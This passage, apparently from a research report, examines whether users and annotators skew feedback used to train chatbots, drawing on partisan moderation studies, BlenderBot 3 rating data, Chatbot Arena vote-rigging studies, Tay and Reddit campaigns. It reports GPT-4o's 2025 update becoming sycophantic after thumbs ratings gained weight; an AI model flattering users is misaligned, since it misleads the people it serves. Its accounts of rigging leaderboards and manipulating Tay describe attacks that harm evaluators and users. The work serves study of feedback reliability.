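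### Facts, preferences and party in content removal

Whether a social media company should remove a false post is a closer match for many labelling tasks, because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, distinguish three reasons why Democrats and Republicans might give different answers:

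- **Fact gap:** they disagree about whether the post is false.
- **Preference gap:** they disagree about whether companies should remove false posts in general, whichever side the posts help.
- **Party promotion:** they want to keep false posts that help their own party and remove those that help the other one.

In the summer of 2021, the researchers showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two false headlines each from a bank of 18, one favouring the person's own party and one favouring the opposing party. A typical pro-Republican headline claimed that Joe Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it. To remove disagreement about whether the headlines were true, the researchers told everyone that independent fact-checkers had established that each one was false. They then asked whether the company should remove the headline, whether removal would be censorship, and whether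 the person would report it as harmful.

They separated the other two reasons with a regression:

Y = γ_D·D + γ_R·R + β_D·(D × H_D) + β_R·(R × H_R) + error

Y is 1 if the person wants the headline removed and 0 if not. D is 1 for a Democrat, and R is 1 for a Republican. H_D is 1 if the headline favours Democrats, and H_R is 1 if it favours Republicans. So γ_D is the chance that a Democrat would remove a headline favouring Republicans, and β_D is how much that chance changes when the headline favours Democrats. The terms for Republicans work the same way. The difference between γ_D and γ_R measures the preference gap, and a negative β is a sign of party promotion.

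| Would remove the headline | Headline favours Democrats | Headline favours Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 64% | 75% |
| Republicans | 34% | 34% |

When each party judged headlines that favoured its opponents, Democrats wanted to remove 75 per cent and Republicans 34 per cent, a preference gap of 41 points. Democrats were 11 points more lenient towards headlines that helped their own side (party promotion), while Republicans treated both kinds alike. The pattern was similar for reporting headlines as harmful, with a preference gap of 30 points and 13 points of party promotion among Democrats. On censorship, the preference gap was 37 points and neither side showed party promotion.

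Party promotion narrowed the overall gap in removal between the parties. If Democrats had treated every headline as they treated the pro-Republican ones, it would have been 41 points, but their leniency towards pro-Democratic headlines reduced it to about 35. A developer who saw only the overall gap between two groups of annotators could miss favouritism that made their labels more similar.

It is less certain that only Democrats were promoting their party. Appel and colleagues chose headlines of similar intensity and topic, but acknowledge that they may not be perfectly comparable. Suppose the pro-Republican headlines were somewhat nastier, enough to make anyone 5 points more likely to remove them. Then Democrats would have favoured their own side by only 6 points, and Republicans would have favoured theirs by 5, because they did not remove more of the nastier pro-Republican headlines. The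 figures in the table support a combined total of about 11 points of party promotion, but how it divides between the parties depends on how well the researchers matched the headlines.

Telling respondents that the headlines were false did not fully close the fact gap, and they still rated a fifth of them as accurate. Democrats rated 25 per cent of the headlines that favoured their own party as accurate, and 11 per cent of those that favoured Republicans. Republicans rated 32 per cent of the headlines that favoured their own party as accurate, and 21 per cent of those that favoured Democrats. Some of what looked like party promotion might therefore have been sincere belief.

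To check this, Appel and colleagues looked only at people who rated a headline as inaccurate, and then only at eight headlines that both parties mostly disbelieved to a similar degree. The preference gap stayed about the same, and Democrats still showed some party promotion. The researchers also estimated how much of the Democrats' leniency was associated with believing the headline. Belief accounted for 6.5 points of the 10.3-point difference in removal, leaving 3.9, and for 3.5 points of the 10.9-point difference in reporting a headline as harmful, leaving 7.4.

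These splits assume that nothing else influences both a person's belief in a headline and their wish to remove it. They also treat the accuracy ratings as sincere, although nobody was paid to rate accurately. A Democrat who called a false headline accurate just to support her side would count as believing it, so the remaining 3.9 points could be too low. The figure could be too high if the four-point accuracy scale missed some of what people believed.

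Party promotion is the part that most resembles shading, but it differs because the researchers asked what the company *should* do. A Democrat who wants a false headline kept up because it hurts Republicans, and answers that it should stay, has reported her wishes correctly. She may also sincerely think that a lie about Biden does more harm than the same lie about a Republican. The answers also didn't remove any headlines, and Appel and colleagues note that people may behave differently on a real platform, where their clicks have consequences.

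The preference gap need not come from deep moral values either, since people can sincerely hold a position they adopted from their party's leaders. The researchers suggest that this may have happened here, and they cite work from about 15 years earlier in which Democrats were the stronger defenders of free speech.

In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) found support for the view that party promotion is small compared with the preference gap. They showed 2,564 people posts that denied the Holocaust, climate change or an election result, or that opposed vaccines, and varied details about the poster. The poster's politics had little or no effect on whether people wanted the post removed. Supporters of the two parties still disagreed about removal, and Appel and colleagues report that the gap was 30 percentage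 points for Holocaust denial.

### Using these designs on feedback for AI

Developers could use the payment design wherever a labeling question has a right answer. For example, they could show annotators pairs of answers on gun control in which one answer misstates a crime figure. The error would sometimes help the case for stricter laws and sometimes hurt it. Developers would ask all the annotators which answer is more accurate and pay a random half of them for being right. If supporters of stricter laws missed more errors that helped their case than errors that hurt it, and payment reduced the difference, some of those mistakes did not come from fixed beliefs. The annotators might have been shading their answers, cheering for their side or just reading carelessly.

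Professional annotators may give fewer partisan answers than survey respondents do. Their instructions normally tell them to be accurate, and in the 2008 experiment an appeal for accuracy reduced partisan answers about as well as money did. A user who clicks thumbs-down on a chatbot gets no such appeal, so she is more like the half of respondents who were not offered money.

The wording of the question probably matters too. In daily Gallup polling data, Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) found that politics affected answers about the state of society the most and answers about people's own finances less. By the same logic, politics may influence a rater more when she is asked whether an answer is good for the public than when she is asked whether it solved her problem.

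Payment cannot help when the label is a value judgement. If two answers on gun control are equally accurate, the developer has no correct choice to reward. Paying annotators to match a panel of experts would only encourage them to guess the panel's opinion, much as the players in the sweets game learned to agree with one another.

Appel and colleagues' approach does not require a correct label. A developer could write two answers with the same tone and the same exaggeration, one favouring stricter gun laws and the other opposing them, and ask different annotators from the same political group to score each one. If the two answers really match and the group marks down the exaggeration only when it helps the other side, the group is applying a double standard. But an annotator may hold that double standard sincerely, because she thinks that exaggerating the case against gun control leads to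 deaths.

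## What feedback records from public chatbots and leaderboards show

Most of the people described so far were answering researchers' questions or doing paid work. Records from public chatbots and leaderboards cover people who gave feedback because they wanted to. These records can show how often users give feedback and how much other people agree with it.

One of the most detailed public records comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022.

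### What BlenderBot's users clicked

Users of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 could give any of its messages a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they picked a reason from a menu and the chatbot apologised. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reported the clicks on about 24,000 messages from an early trial, whose users Meta found through a small advertising campaign. The trial covered a small version with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a large one with 175 billion. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2.8 million messages that the chatbot sent between its public launch and mid-November 2022.

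| Share of the chatbot's messages | Trial, small version | Trial, large version | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 3.41% | 4.00% | 2.26% |
| Disliked as off topic or ignoring the user | 1.49% | 1.15% | 0.85% |
| Disliked as nonsensical or incorrect | 1.25% | 1.10% | 1.04% |
| Disliked as rude or inappropriate | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.10% |
| Disliked as spam or advertising | 0.03% | 0.12% | Not listed |
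| Disliked for another reason | 0.35% | 0.46% | 0.21% |
| No click | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.5% |

After BlenderBot's launch, 31 per cent of users gave some feedback. That is far more than the share of messages that received a heart in Han and colleagues' data, but a model trained on these BlenderBot clicks would still learn from fewer than one message in 20.

The menu had no option for "I disagree with this", so a user who honestly disliked the chatbot's opinion on gun control would have had to choose "incorrect", "rude" or "other". The reasons users chose are therefore a poor guide to whether they objected to a message's quality or its politics.

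Meta also kept a banner on the screen saying that feedback could be used to improve the system. This gave users reason to think their clicks mattered. But everyone saw the banner, so there is no comparison group of users who thought their clicks would change nothing.

### How far other people agreed

Shuster and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge a sample of messages from the small version that users had already rated. The crowdworkers agreed with 70 per cent of the users' likes and 79 per cent of their dislikes. This gap is probably a result of how the researchers counted, not a sign that the dislikes were more reliable. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and the researchers counted it as disliked if any one of them disliked it. One crowdworker's dislike was therefore enough to overrule a user's like or confirm a user's dislike.

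The size of this effect depends on how closely the three crowdworkers' judgements were related. Suppose they judged independently, and each had a chance p of disliking a message. The chance that at least one of them did so is

1 − (1 − p)³

Suppose the three crowdworkers judged each message independently. For messages that users had liked, the chance that at least one crowdworker disliked the message is 30 per cent if each had about an 11 per cent chance of disliking it. For messages that users had disliked, it is 79 per cent if each had about a 41 per cent chance. A majority vote would have given very different results, because two of the three would have had to dislike a message. If the three had always agreed, the counting rule would have made no difference.

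Xu and colleagues used a majority vote when they repeated the check on the later data. They report results separately for each type of dislike, and the table combines them, weighted by how common each type was.

| | Any one of three (trial) | Majority, if the trial's crowdworkers judged independently | Majority (after launch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with likes | 70% | About 97% | 90% |
| Agreement with dislikes | 79% | About 36% | About 51% |

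The later figures differ from the earlier ones in the direction expected from the rule change. The two samples come from different periods and versions of the chatbot, so the rule change may not explain the whole difference.

The 90 per cent agreement on likes is not far above chance. Crowdworkers judged 82.5 per cent of the unrated messages to be good, so likes given at random would have matched their judgement about that often. The dislikes are more informative. Random dislikes would have matched the crowdworkers' judgement about 17 per cent of the time, and users' dislikes matched it about three times as often.

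Agreement varied with the reason users gave. Crowdworkers judged 38 per cent of the messages marked "off topic" to be good, compared with 53 per cent of those marked "nonsensical" and 71 per cent of those marked "other". Some users might have chosen "other" because they objected to an opinion and no other option fit.

Crowdworkers rejected about half of all dislikes, but we can't infer from this how many were false. The crowdworkers were reading somebody else's conversation and may not have known what the user wanted from the chatbot. Xu and colleagues attributed the high rates of disagreement to the difficulty of judging conversation. Nor is half an upper limit, because a user who wants to change the chatbot can also dislike messages that happen to be bad.

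By the same figures, users disliked roughly 7 in 100 of the messages that crowdworkers judged bad and about 1 in 100 of those they judged good. So even if every click was sincere, users were selective and left more than nine in ten bad messages without a dislike. Their complaints could therefore have been honest but one-sided, like those seen on Community Notes.

### Rude users and false ratings

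Shuster and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge the human users' messages. The crowdworkers judged 31 per cent of the messages to be bad, and 42 per cent of the bad ones (about 13 per cent of all messages) to be rude or inappropriate. Users who wrote one unsafe message were more likely than others to write more of them, and the researchers describe a set of "troll" users.

The crowdworkers were judging what users typed, so their judgments don't show that many of the ratings were false too. A person can swear at a chatbot and still click thumbs-down only on answers that he thinks are bad. Shuster and colleagues left open whether adversarial users caused the disagreements over likes and dislikes.

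Xu and colleagues came closer to an answer by dividing the later conversations into two groups. They called a conversation adversarial if the chatbot's safety filter had flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages, and standard otherwise. About 30 per cent of participants fell into the adversarial group. The researchers call the division "relatively arbitrary". Adversarial conversations averaged about 25 messages, and at that length two flagged messages were enough to exceed the threshold.

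| | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's messages that users liked | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Chatbot's messages that users disliked | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Unrated messages that crowdworkers judged good | 85% | 77% |
| Liked messages that crowdworkers judged good | 92% | 81% |
| Disliked messages that crowdworkers judged good | About 50% | About 45% |

Crowdworkers rejected a slightly smaller share of the dislikes from adversarial conversations than of other dislikes. They should have rejected a larger share if the people in those conversations had habitually disliked good answers, although the difference is partly because the chatbot gave more bad answers there. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback was probably genuine even in toxic conversations. The users in adversarial conversations received 29 per cent of the chatbot's messages but, going by the rates in the table, gave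 only about a fifth of the feedback.

Likes in adversarial conversations are a little more suspicious. In standard conversations, crowdworkers judged 8 per cent of liked messages to be bad, about half the rate for unrated messages. In adversarial conversations, they judged 19 per cent of liked messages to be bad, compared with 23 per cent of unrated ones, so a like was a much weaker sign of quality. Someone who goads a chatbot into saying something outrageous may like the message because he finds it funny, because he wants to cause trouble, or because he wants the chatbot to talk like that more often. Only the last of these is shading, and the like alone doesn't show which reason he had.

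Crowdworkers also rejected half of the "inappropriate" labels from adversarial conversations, compared with 44 per cent of those from standard ones. That could mean some abusive users falsely accused the chatbot of being abusive. But the difference is only six percentage points, and "inappropriate" was the rarest kind of dislike.

The division into groups could not have identified a polite person who shades her feedback. If she discusses gun control in civil language and clicks thumbs-down on every answer that opposes it, the safety filter flags nothing and her conversation counts as standard.

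Xu and colleagues also tried to clean the feedback by removing users whose ratings often contradicted a model's predictions. This raised their reward model's accuracy only from 80.7 to 82.0 per cent. Perhaps few users were giving harmful feedback, or perhaps the method missed most of those who were. Some of the users it removed may have just had unusual tastes.

A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8 per cent, with about a quarter as many labels. But the researchers measured accuracy on examples where three crowdworkers had all agreed, so the test favoured a model trained on crowdworkers' labels. The difference in accuracy shows that users and crowdworkers applied different standards, but it doesn't measure dishonesty.

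Users' clicks affected the improved chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, only indirectly, by helping to train the reward model along with crowdworkers' labels and existing safety datasets. The reward model and a safety filter then labelled the chatbot's earlier messages as good or bad. The researchers discarded messages labelled good if they came from conversations with users who had written something unsafe. Crowdworkers judged 94.4 per cent of the new chatbot's answers to be good, up from 85.3 per cent. Any false clicks did not stop the training from working, but because it also relied on so many other labels, the improvement is a poor guide to how common false clicks were.

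BlenderBot's figures may be a poor guide to how people treat other chatbots. After the launch attracted press coverage, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, Meta and its chief executive. Xu and colleagues report far fewer adversarial conversations in the trial before launch, although crowdworkers judged a similar share of users' messages rude in both periods. They also mention that most players behaved well in a fantasy role-playing game with a chatbot, where they received a score for staying in character. People's behaviour seems to depend heavily on how a company presents its chatbot and who tries it.

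### How ordinary clicks made ChatGPT flatter people

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, is the best-known case of user ratings contributing to a bad result. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model's responses were sycophantic. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

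OpenAI had made several changes at once to make better use of users' feedback, what ChatGPT remembered about them, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably made the flattery worse.

A simplified example shows how this can happen without any change in how people click. Suppose that training rewards each answer with a weighted average of two scores:

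total = w × main score + (1 − w) × thumbs score

Suppose a frank answer gets a main score of 0.8 and a thumbs score of 0.5, and a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.7. If the main score has 80 per cent of the weight and the thumbs score has the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.54. If the main score's weight falls to 30 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.64 to 0.59. Users slightly prefer the flattering answer in both cases, and the developer has changed only how much that preference counts.

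The numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights. Its explanation could be true even if every user gave honest feedback. A user who clicks thumbs-up because he liked the praise for his business plan is reporting his real reaction.

OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on a trial with a small number of users. The company looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. The results were good. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test designed to measure flattery and decided to trust the users. Counting thumbs-ups is a poor way to detect that a model has learned to win them in the wrong way. It would also be a poor way to detect that some users had been shading their ratings, if they kept doing so during the test.

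### Votes that leaderboards discard or correct

People have a more obvious motive to misreport on leaderboards, since companies gain publicity from a high rank and users have favourites. Leaderboard operators have published some figures on the votes they remove, but most of these figures concern problems other than deliberate misreporting.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site's first nine months or so, when about 90,000 users cast around 240,000 votes. The average user voted fewer than three times, which makes it hard to spot a pattern in most people's votes. The researchers proposed a test that compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. Suppose model B has won 9 of 99 earlier contests against model A, and a new user votes for B. The test gives this vote a score of (1 + 9) / (1 + 99) = 0.10, which means such a vote is fairly unusual.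 A user would stand out only after a long run of such votes.

To try the test, the researchers searched by hand for users who were clearly behaving oddly and found 25 who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts. Such prompts suggest boredom, mischief or an automated program more than a plan to raise one model's rank. Someone who sincerely prefers an unpopular model's style could also fail the test, and a partisan who voted strategically in a few close contests would pass.

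LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), published under one of Arena's earlier names, gives figures for the whole site. In July 2025 the company tightened two of its filters. One keeps only a limited number of the votes on very common prompts, which removes about 10 per cent of all votes. The other labels votes from conversations in which a user tries to find out which model is answering, for example by asking its name. It labels fewer than 4 per cent of votes.

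LMArena does not describe either group as manipulation. Thousands of people might type the same greeting to try out the site, and their votes may be sincere. The filter removes those votes because greetings would otherwise count for too much in the ranking.

Asking a model's name is closer to what a dishonest voter would do, since someone who wants to help a particular company has to know which answer came from its model. But it is also a natural question for an honest user to ask, so the 4 per cent figure probably greatly overestimates how many people ask in order to cheat. Nor is it an upper limit on the total amount of cheating, because some voters may think they can recognise a model from its style and never ask.

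More recent data show that votes can be biased without looking suspicious. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these contests favoured both the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

The preference for the left-hand answer looks like low effort. The preference for the same company could be loyalty, but people may just like a conversation to continue in the same style, or they may have originally chosen that company's model because its answers suit them. Arena could correct for both biases without knowing why people voted as they did. It added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula so that the fitting step estimates each advantage separately from the models' scores.

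This kind of correction works because Arena knows which answer was on the left and which company wrote the earlier replies. To correct for politically motivated votes, it would need to know which side each answer helps and which side each voter is on.

### What simulations add

Several research groups have calculated how many dishonest votes it would take to change a ranking. They mostly worked with copies of old voting data, so their results show how fragile the rankings are but don't measure how many people have tried to manipulate them.

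In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), researchers took about 55,000 real votes, assumed they were all honest, and added false ones. Rankings changed substantially when a tenth of the votes were cast to promote one model. The team also used a program to vote on the live site in October 2024. The site accepted the votes, but this doesn't show that they affected the ranking, because an operator can discard votes later.

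Two studies from 2025 found that relatively few votes could change a model's position on the leaderboard. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that roughly a thousand votes were enough to move a chosen model up or down in an offline copy of the leaderboard. The researchers worked with the site's operators, who added further defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* used about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred new ones could improve a model's position.

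For comparison, models on the site averaged about 8,000 votes each in January 2024, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 before a model can appear on the leaderboard. A few hundred votes would be a lot of work for one person clicking by hand, but not for a company's staff or a large online community.

Researchers at MIT and IBM found that they could change the top model on one ranking by removing 2 of its 57,477 votes, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. This can happen when the top two models have nearly equal scores. Two accidental clicks could have the same effect as two dishonest votes, so a surprising change at the top of a leaderboard is weak evidence that anyone has rigged it.

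### What the companies have not published

Xu and colleagues point out that academic researchers have no access to interaction data from commercial chatbots. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI doesn't say how many ratings it used, what share of users gave them or whether it filtered out suspicious ones. Arena publishes its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work, but its evaluation policy includes no figure for votes Arena suspects are dishonest.

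Companies have a fair reason to keep some of this private, since a detailed description of a filter would help people evade it. It would be much less risky to report how many ratings they discard each year and why, without explaining how they find them.

It would also help to know how the clicks are spread across users. Suppose a company receives 100,000 thumbs-downs on political answers. If 50,000 people gave two each, a few who shade their ratings will hardly matter. But if 500 people gave half of them, at 100 each, that small group would have far more influence on the model than other users. They might be enthusiasts who rate honestly, but the company couldn't detect their influence from the total number of clicks.

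Meta's release is an exception to this secrecy. It includes the conversations, the clicks and the comments that some users typed after a thumbs-down. Xu and colleagues did not use these comments in their study, but a researcher could search them for users who explained what they wanted the chatbot to learn, although someone trying to mislead Meta would have little reason to say so.

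## Reported campaigns and people's own accounts of skewing feedback

Clicks alone don't show why people made them, but people sometimes say why. An organiser who wants others to vote a chatbot down has to ask them to, and an annotator may tell an interviewer what she was trying to do.

A person can shade her feedback alone, even if the model doesn't change. A successful campaign would have to meet four conditions: people use the system's own feedback channel, they act together, they give ratings they don't believe, and the model changes as a result. The table applies these conditions to five cases.

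| Case | Did people use the feedback channel? | Did they coordinate? | Were they insincere? | Did the model change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT is said to have stopped speaking Croatian after Croatian users voted its answers down | Yes, as people tell it | Not as people tell it | No sign of it | Claimed, without evidence |
| ChatGPT became more flattering after an update that used thumbs ratings (2025) | Yes | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes, and OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed |
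| Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse (2016) | No, they sent it messages | Yes, according to Microsoft | Much of it looks like trolling | Its posts did, but it is unclear how much it learned |
| Reddit users voted down OpenAI's question session on GPT-5.1 (2025) | No, they voted on Reddit | Not shown | Apparently not | Not shown |
| Marketers filled a Reddit forum with posts meant to sway chatbots (2026) | No, they wrote posts | Yes | Yes, at least for the fake posts | Answers reportedly did, but nobody has shown that a model did |

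None of these cases is a documented thumbs-down campaign that was shown to affect a model. Two of them involve ratings of a chatbot's answers, but there is no sign that anyone rated insincerely in either. The people who most clearly acted in bad faith, in the Tay and marketing cases, did not rate anything.

### The model that stopped speaking Croatian

*Lost in Translation*, an article by the translation company Ciklopea, repeats what it calls "a popular story from the AI community". GPT supposedly stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users had voted down too many of its answers. The article gives no source, date or model version. The story is only an anecdote without an account from someone who saw the ratings or worked on the training.

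Even if the story is true, it is probably not evidence of deliberate shading. In Ciklopea's version, the users discouraged the model "unintentionally". The article also describes language models mixing up the South Slavic languages, which gives Croatian speakers a good reason to complain. In one example, a message telling a customer that his account is closed starts in Croatian and switches to Serbian Cyrillic. Someone who clicks thumbs-down on that is rating it accurately. Croatian users might also be harsher judges than other people, but their ratings would still be sincere.

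Harsh ratings alone would not teach a model to avoid a language. If Croatian users rated replies in Croatian and English equally harshly, the model would gain nothing by switching to English. The story can be true only if the reward model generalized wrongly from incomplete data.

Suppose users dislike 10 per cent of the English answers they rate and 30 per cent of the Croatian ones. Suppose also that Croatian speakers have hardly ever received a reply in English. The reward model may learn that Croatian text scores badly and so predict a higher score for an English reply to a Croatian question. Training would then push the chatbot towards English, even if Croatian speakers would dislike those replies more. A developer could reduce the problem by comparing each rating with the average for its language, but this would hide a real fault if the Croatian answers were worse than the English ones.

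A campaign could skew ratings more easily in a small language than in a large one. Suppose a company normally receives a million ratings a day, of which 2,000 are for answers in Croatian. If 200 people each voted down ten Croatian answers, they would add another 2,000 votes, making up half of that day's Croatian ratings but only about 0.2 per cent of the total. A company that monitored only the total would probably miss them.

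It is also unclear whether thumbs ratings could have had this effect at the time, because the date of the Croatian episode is unknown. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, described the April 2025 update as the first in which the company added a reward based on thumbs data. If he is right and the episode happened earlier, user feedback must have affected the model by another route. At least one existed, since *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' feedback on false answers, together with labelled comparisons, to train reward models for GPT-4. That feedback was about factual errors, though, so it is weak evidence that user feedback could make a model stop using a language.

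A model can also develop strange habits for reasons unrelated to its users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces GPT-5.5's unusually frequent goblin metaphors in early testing to the training of a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. OpenAI had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them, and the habit spread. An outsider who saw only the model's outputs might have guessed that users kept clicking thumbs-up on goblin metaphors. OpenAI found a different cause by examining its own training, which nobody telling the Croatian story seems to have done.

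### Tay and the two Reddit cases

People often cite Tay as proof that the public will corrupt a chatbot if given the chance. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and other abusive messages. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a weakness in the system.

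The attackers typed messages to Tay but did not rate its answers. They got some of the worst posts by telling it to repeat their words, so those posts don't show that it had learned anything. A person who types a slur to see a company's product repeat it is probably trolling, though some users may have seriously wanted a racist chatbot. Tay is good evidence that people will gang up on a chatbot for fun, but much weaker evidence that they will misreport their opinions to train one.

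The people who voted down OpenAI's question session had a clearer aim. OpenAI had invited Reddit users to ask about GPT-5.1, which it presented as warmer and more conversational. Within hours the post had more than 1,200 comments and over 1,300 downvotes, according to The Decoder. Many users objected to a safety system that sent their messages to a model they hadn't chosen, sometimes after only complaining about work or describing a fight in a fantasy game. Many also wanted GPT-4o back in its earlier form because they found it more empathetic and newer models cold.

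These look like sincere complaints. A large number of downvotes does not show that anyone organised them, since many annoyed people can find the same post on their own. Reddit automatically collapses comments with low scores, and OpenAI noted that this might have hidden some of its staff's answers. During the angry discussion, the company promised to work on the feedback, but that is not evidence that a model changed.

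The protesters had a motive to shade their ratings inside ChatGPT. A protester would be shading if she clicked thumbs-down on a GPT-5.1 answer she thought was good, hoping that OpenAI would make the model more like GPT-4o, but not if the answer struck her as cold. The Decoder describes votes and comments on Reddit, so its account can't show whether anyone rated answers in either way.

The marketing case is more plainly dishonest. Companies and marketing agencies flooded Reddit, especially its forum for "biohackers", with promotional and fake posts meant to influence ChatGPT and Google's AI search, according to *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs*, a summary from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The summary is AI-generated, and the OECD says it does not represent the organisation's official views. The summary asserts that the posts distorted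 chatbots' answers but gives no measurements.

A chatbot that searches the web can find fake posts and repeat their claims without any change to the model itself. The posts could also end up in a later model's training data, but as text rather than ratings.

Still, a marketer who praises a supplement he has never tried, so that a chatbot will recommend it, is doing something close to shading. He says what he does not believe in order to influence an AI system. He also has money at stake and can check the result by asking the chatbot, the conditions that made people misreport in the laboratory games. If the OECD's summary is accurate, some people will mislead an AI system for money.

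### Why ChatGPT's buttons make poor tools for a campaign

Cooper and Zafiroglu studied how the design of ChatGPT's feedback buttons affects how people use them. In May 2023 they surveyed 526 users recruited through social media, online forums and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They then classified the design by which user actions it requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses and allows.

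People had to chat with the model before they could give feedback on it. The interface encouraged quick ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a verdict on whether a second answer was better than the first. Each person rated answers alone, which discouraged groups from giving feedback together. Users could not change a rating later. They could ask the same question again, but they would probably get a different answer.

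This helps to explain why a protest would gather on Reddit, where everyone could see the same post, read the same complaints and watch the votes add up. ChatGPT users, however, see only their own answers and can't see anyone else's ratings. An organiser could ask people to vote down every reply that sounds cold, but couldn't send them all to the same reply, check whether they had clicked or show them that the plan was working.

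The buttons are also a poor way to object to a company's decisions. Users can rate an answer from GPT-5.1, but there is no button for "bring back GPT-4o". They can write a comment, click thumbs-down on answers that aren't the problem, or complain somewhere else. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe how OpenAI narrowed the options. When it launched ChatGPT in 2022, it invited free-form reports of risks and harms through an online form and offered $500 in credits to the winners of a feedback competition. Later it relied more on comment windows, and then on single buttons.

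People can organise outside the interface. About a fifth of the respondents said they had shared feedback about ChatGPT elsewhere. Of these, 42 per cent had used X (formerly Twitter), 18 per cent Facebook and 17 per cent Reddit.

Outsiders would struggle to see the effects of a campaign to skew feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu could not get the feedback that people had submitted through ChatGPT, so they asked users to describe it. If a campaign were large and public, journalists could at least find its appeals for votes. But if 50 people agreed in a private chat to vote down certain answers, only OpenAI could see the votes, and it would have to notice that they were coordinated. The lack of a documented campaign is therefore some evidence against large, public campaigns but very little against small, private ones.

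### What ChatGPT users said they wanted

The survey also shows that some users give feedback because they want to influence the system. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 people who had written comments to choose their main reason for writing the most recent one. The most common reason was to "contribute to AI development". Others wanted to comment on a particular use, report a fault or suggest a feature. Social and ethical concerns were the least common reason, apart from a mixed "other" category.

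Someone can want to improve the system and still rate honestly, and the survey had no question about whether people had ever given a rating they did not believe. The low rank of ethical concerns is mildly reassuring, since people who want to change a chatbot's values have the most reason to exaggerate. But that ranking comes from people who wrote comments, and someone who wanted to mislead OpenAI might prefer a button that requires no explanation.

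Few of these users could tell whether their comments had any effect. Only 11 per cent had heard back from OpenAI, and nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had addressed their reasons for writing. Unlike the players in the voting games, a ChatGPT user who wanted to shade her feedback would have trouble finding out which clicks worked.

The respondents were also unusually keen to give feedback. Of the 400 who said how often they used the thumbs buttons, 53 per cent reported clicking them at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. BlenderBot's users seem to have clicked far less often, although one visit to a chatbot can include many messages. Cooper and Zafiroglu had screened the Prolific respondents with questions about chatbot use and feedback, and 41 per cent of all respondents had used AI or data science tools beyond a basic level. The researchers warn that their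 sample does not represent ChatGPT users in general, or even those who give feedback.

Whether people skew their feedback may depend as much on knowing how to give it as on motive. Among 78 respondents who had not used any of the three feedback methods, the most common explanation was not knowing the methods existed. These respondents can't have shaded feedback through these methods, and a campaign would first have to tell people like them about the methods.

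### What paid workers say

Annotators have more to lose than users if they put their own aims first. Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada studied outsourced data work on three platforms in Venezuela and at a company in Argentina for *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022). They examined 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. They found that workers obeyed instructions because their conditions were insecure and they depended on the income. The instructions reflected the clients' view of the world, and performance measures left workers little freedom to interpret the data differently.

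This fits what most of the Mechanical Turk workers told Hettiachchi and colleagues about the risk of losing payment. Both studies suggest that obedience influences labels more than a wish to steer the system does.

The interviews may understate how often workers quietly follow their own aims, particularly if managers know about the research. Miceli and Posada also studied people who depended heavily on the work, and annotators with another income can take more risks. Laboratories now hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to compare answers, and these annotators may be less obedient as well as more expert.

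Users of music and video platforms admit to sending false signals much more readily than annotators do, as Cen et al. and Haupt et al. found, but users won't be fired for it.

### Employees who say they sabotage AI

In a 2025 survey of office workers, nearly a third admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, commissioned the survey with the research firm Workplace Intelligence.

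"Sabotage" covered a wide range of behaviour, some of it unrelated to how a model learns. Refusing to use AI tools counted, though it gives a model no feedback. So did putting company information into tools the employer had not approved, which is a security problem and may mean that the employee likes AI more than the employer does.

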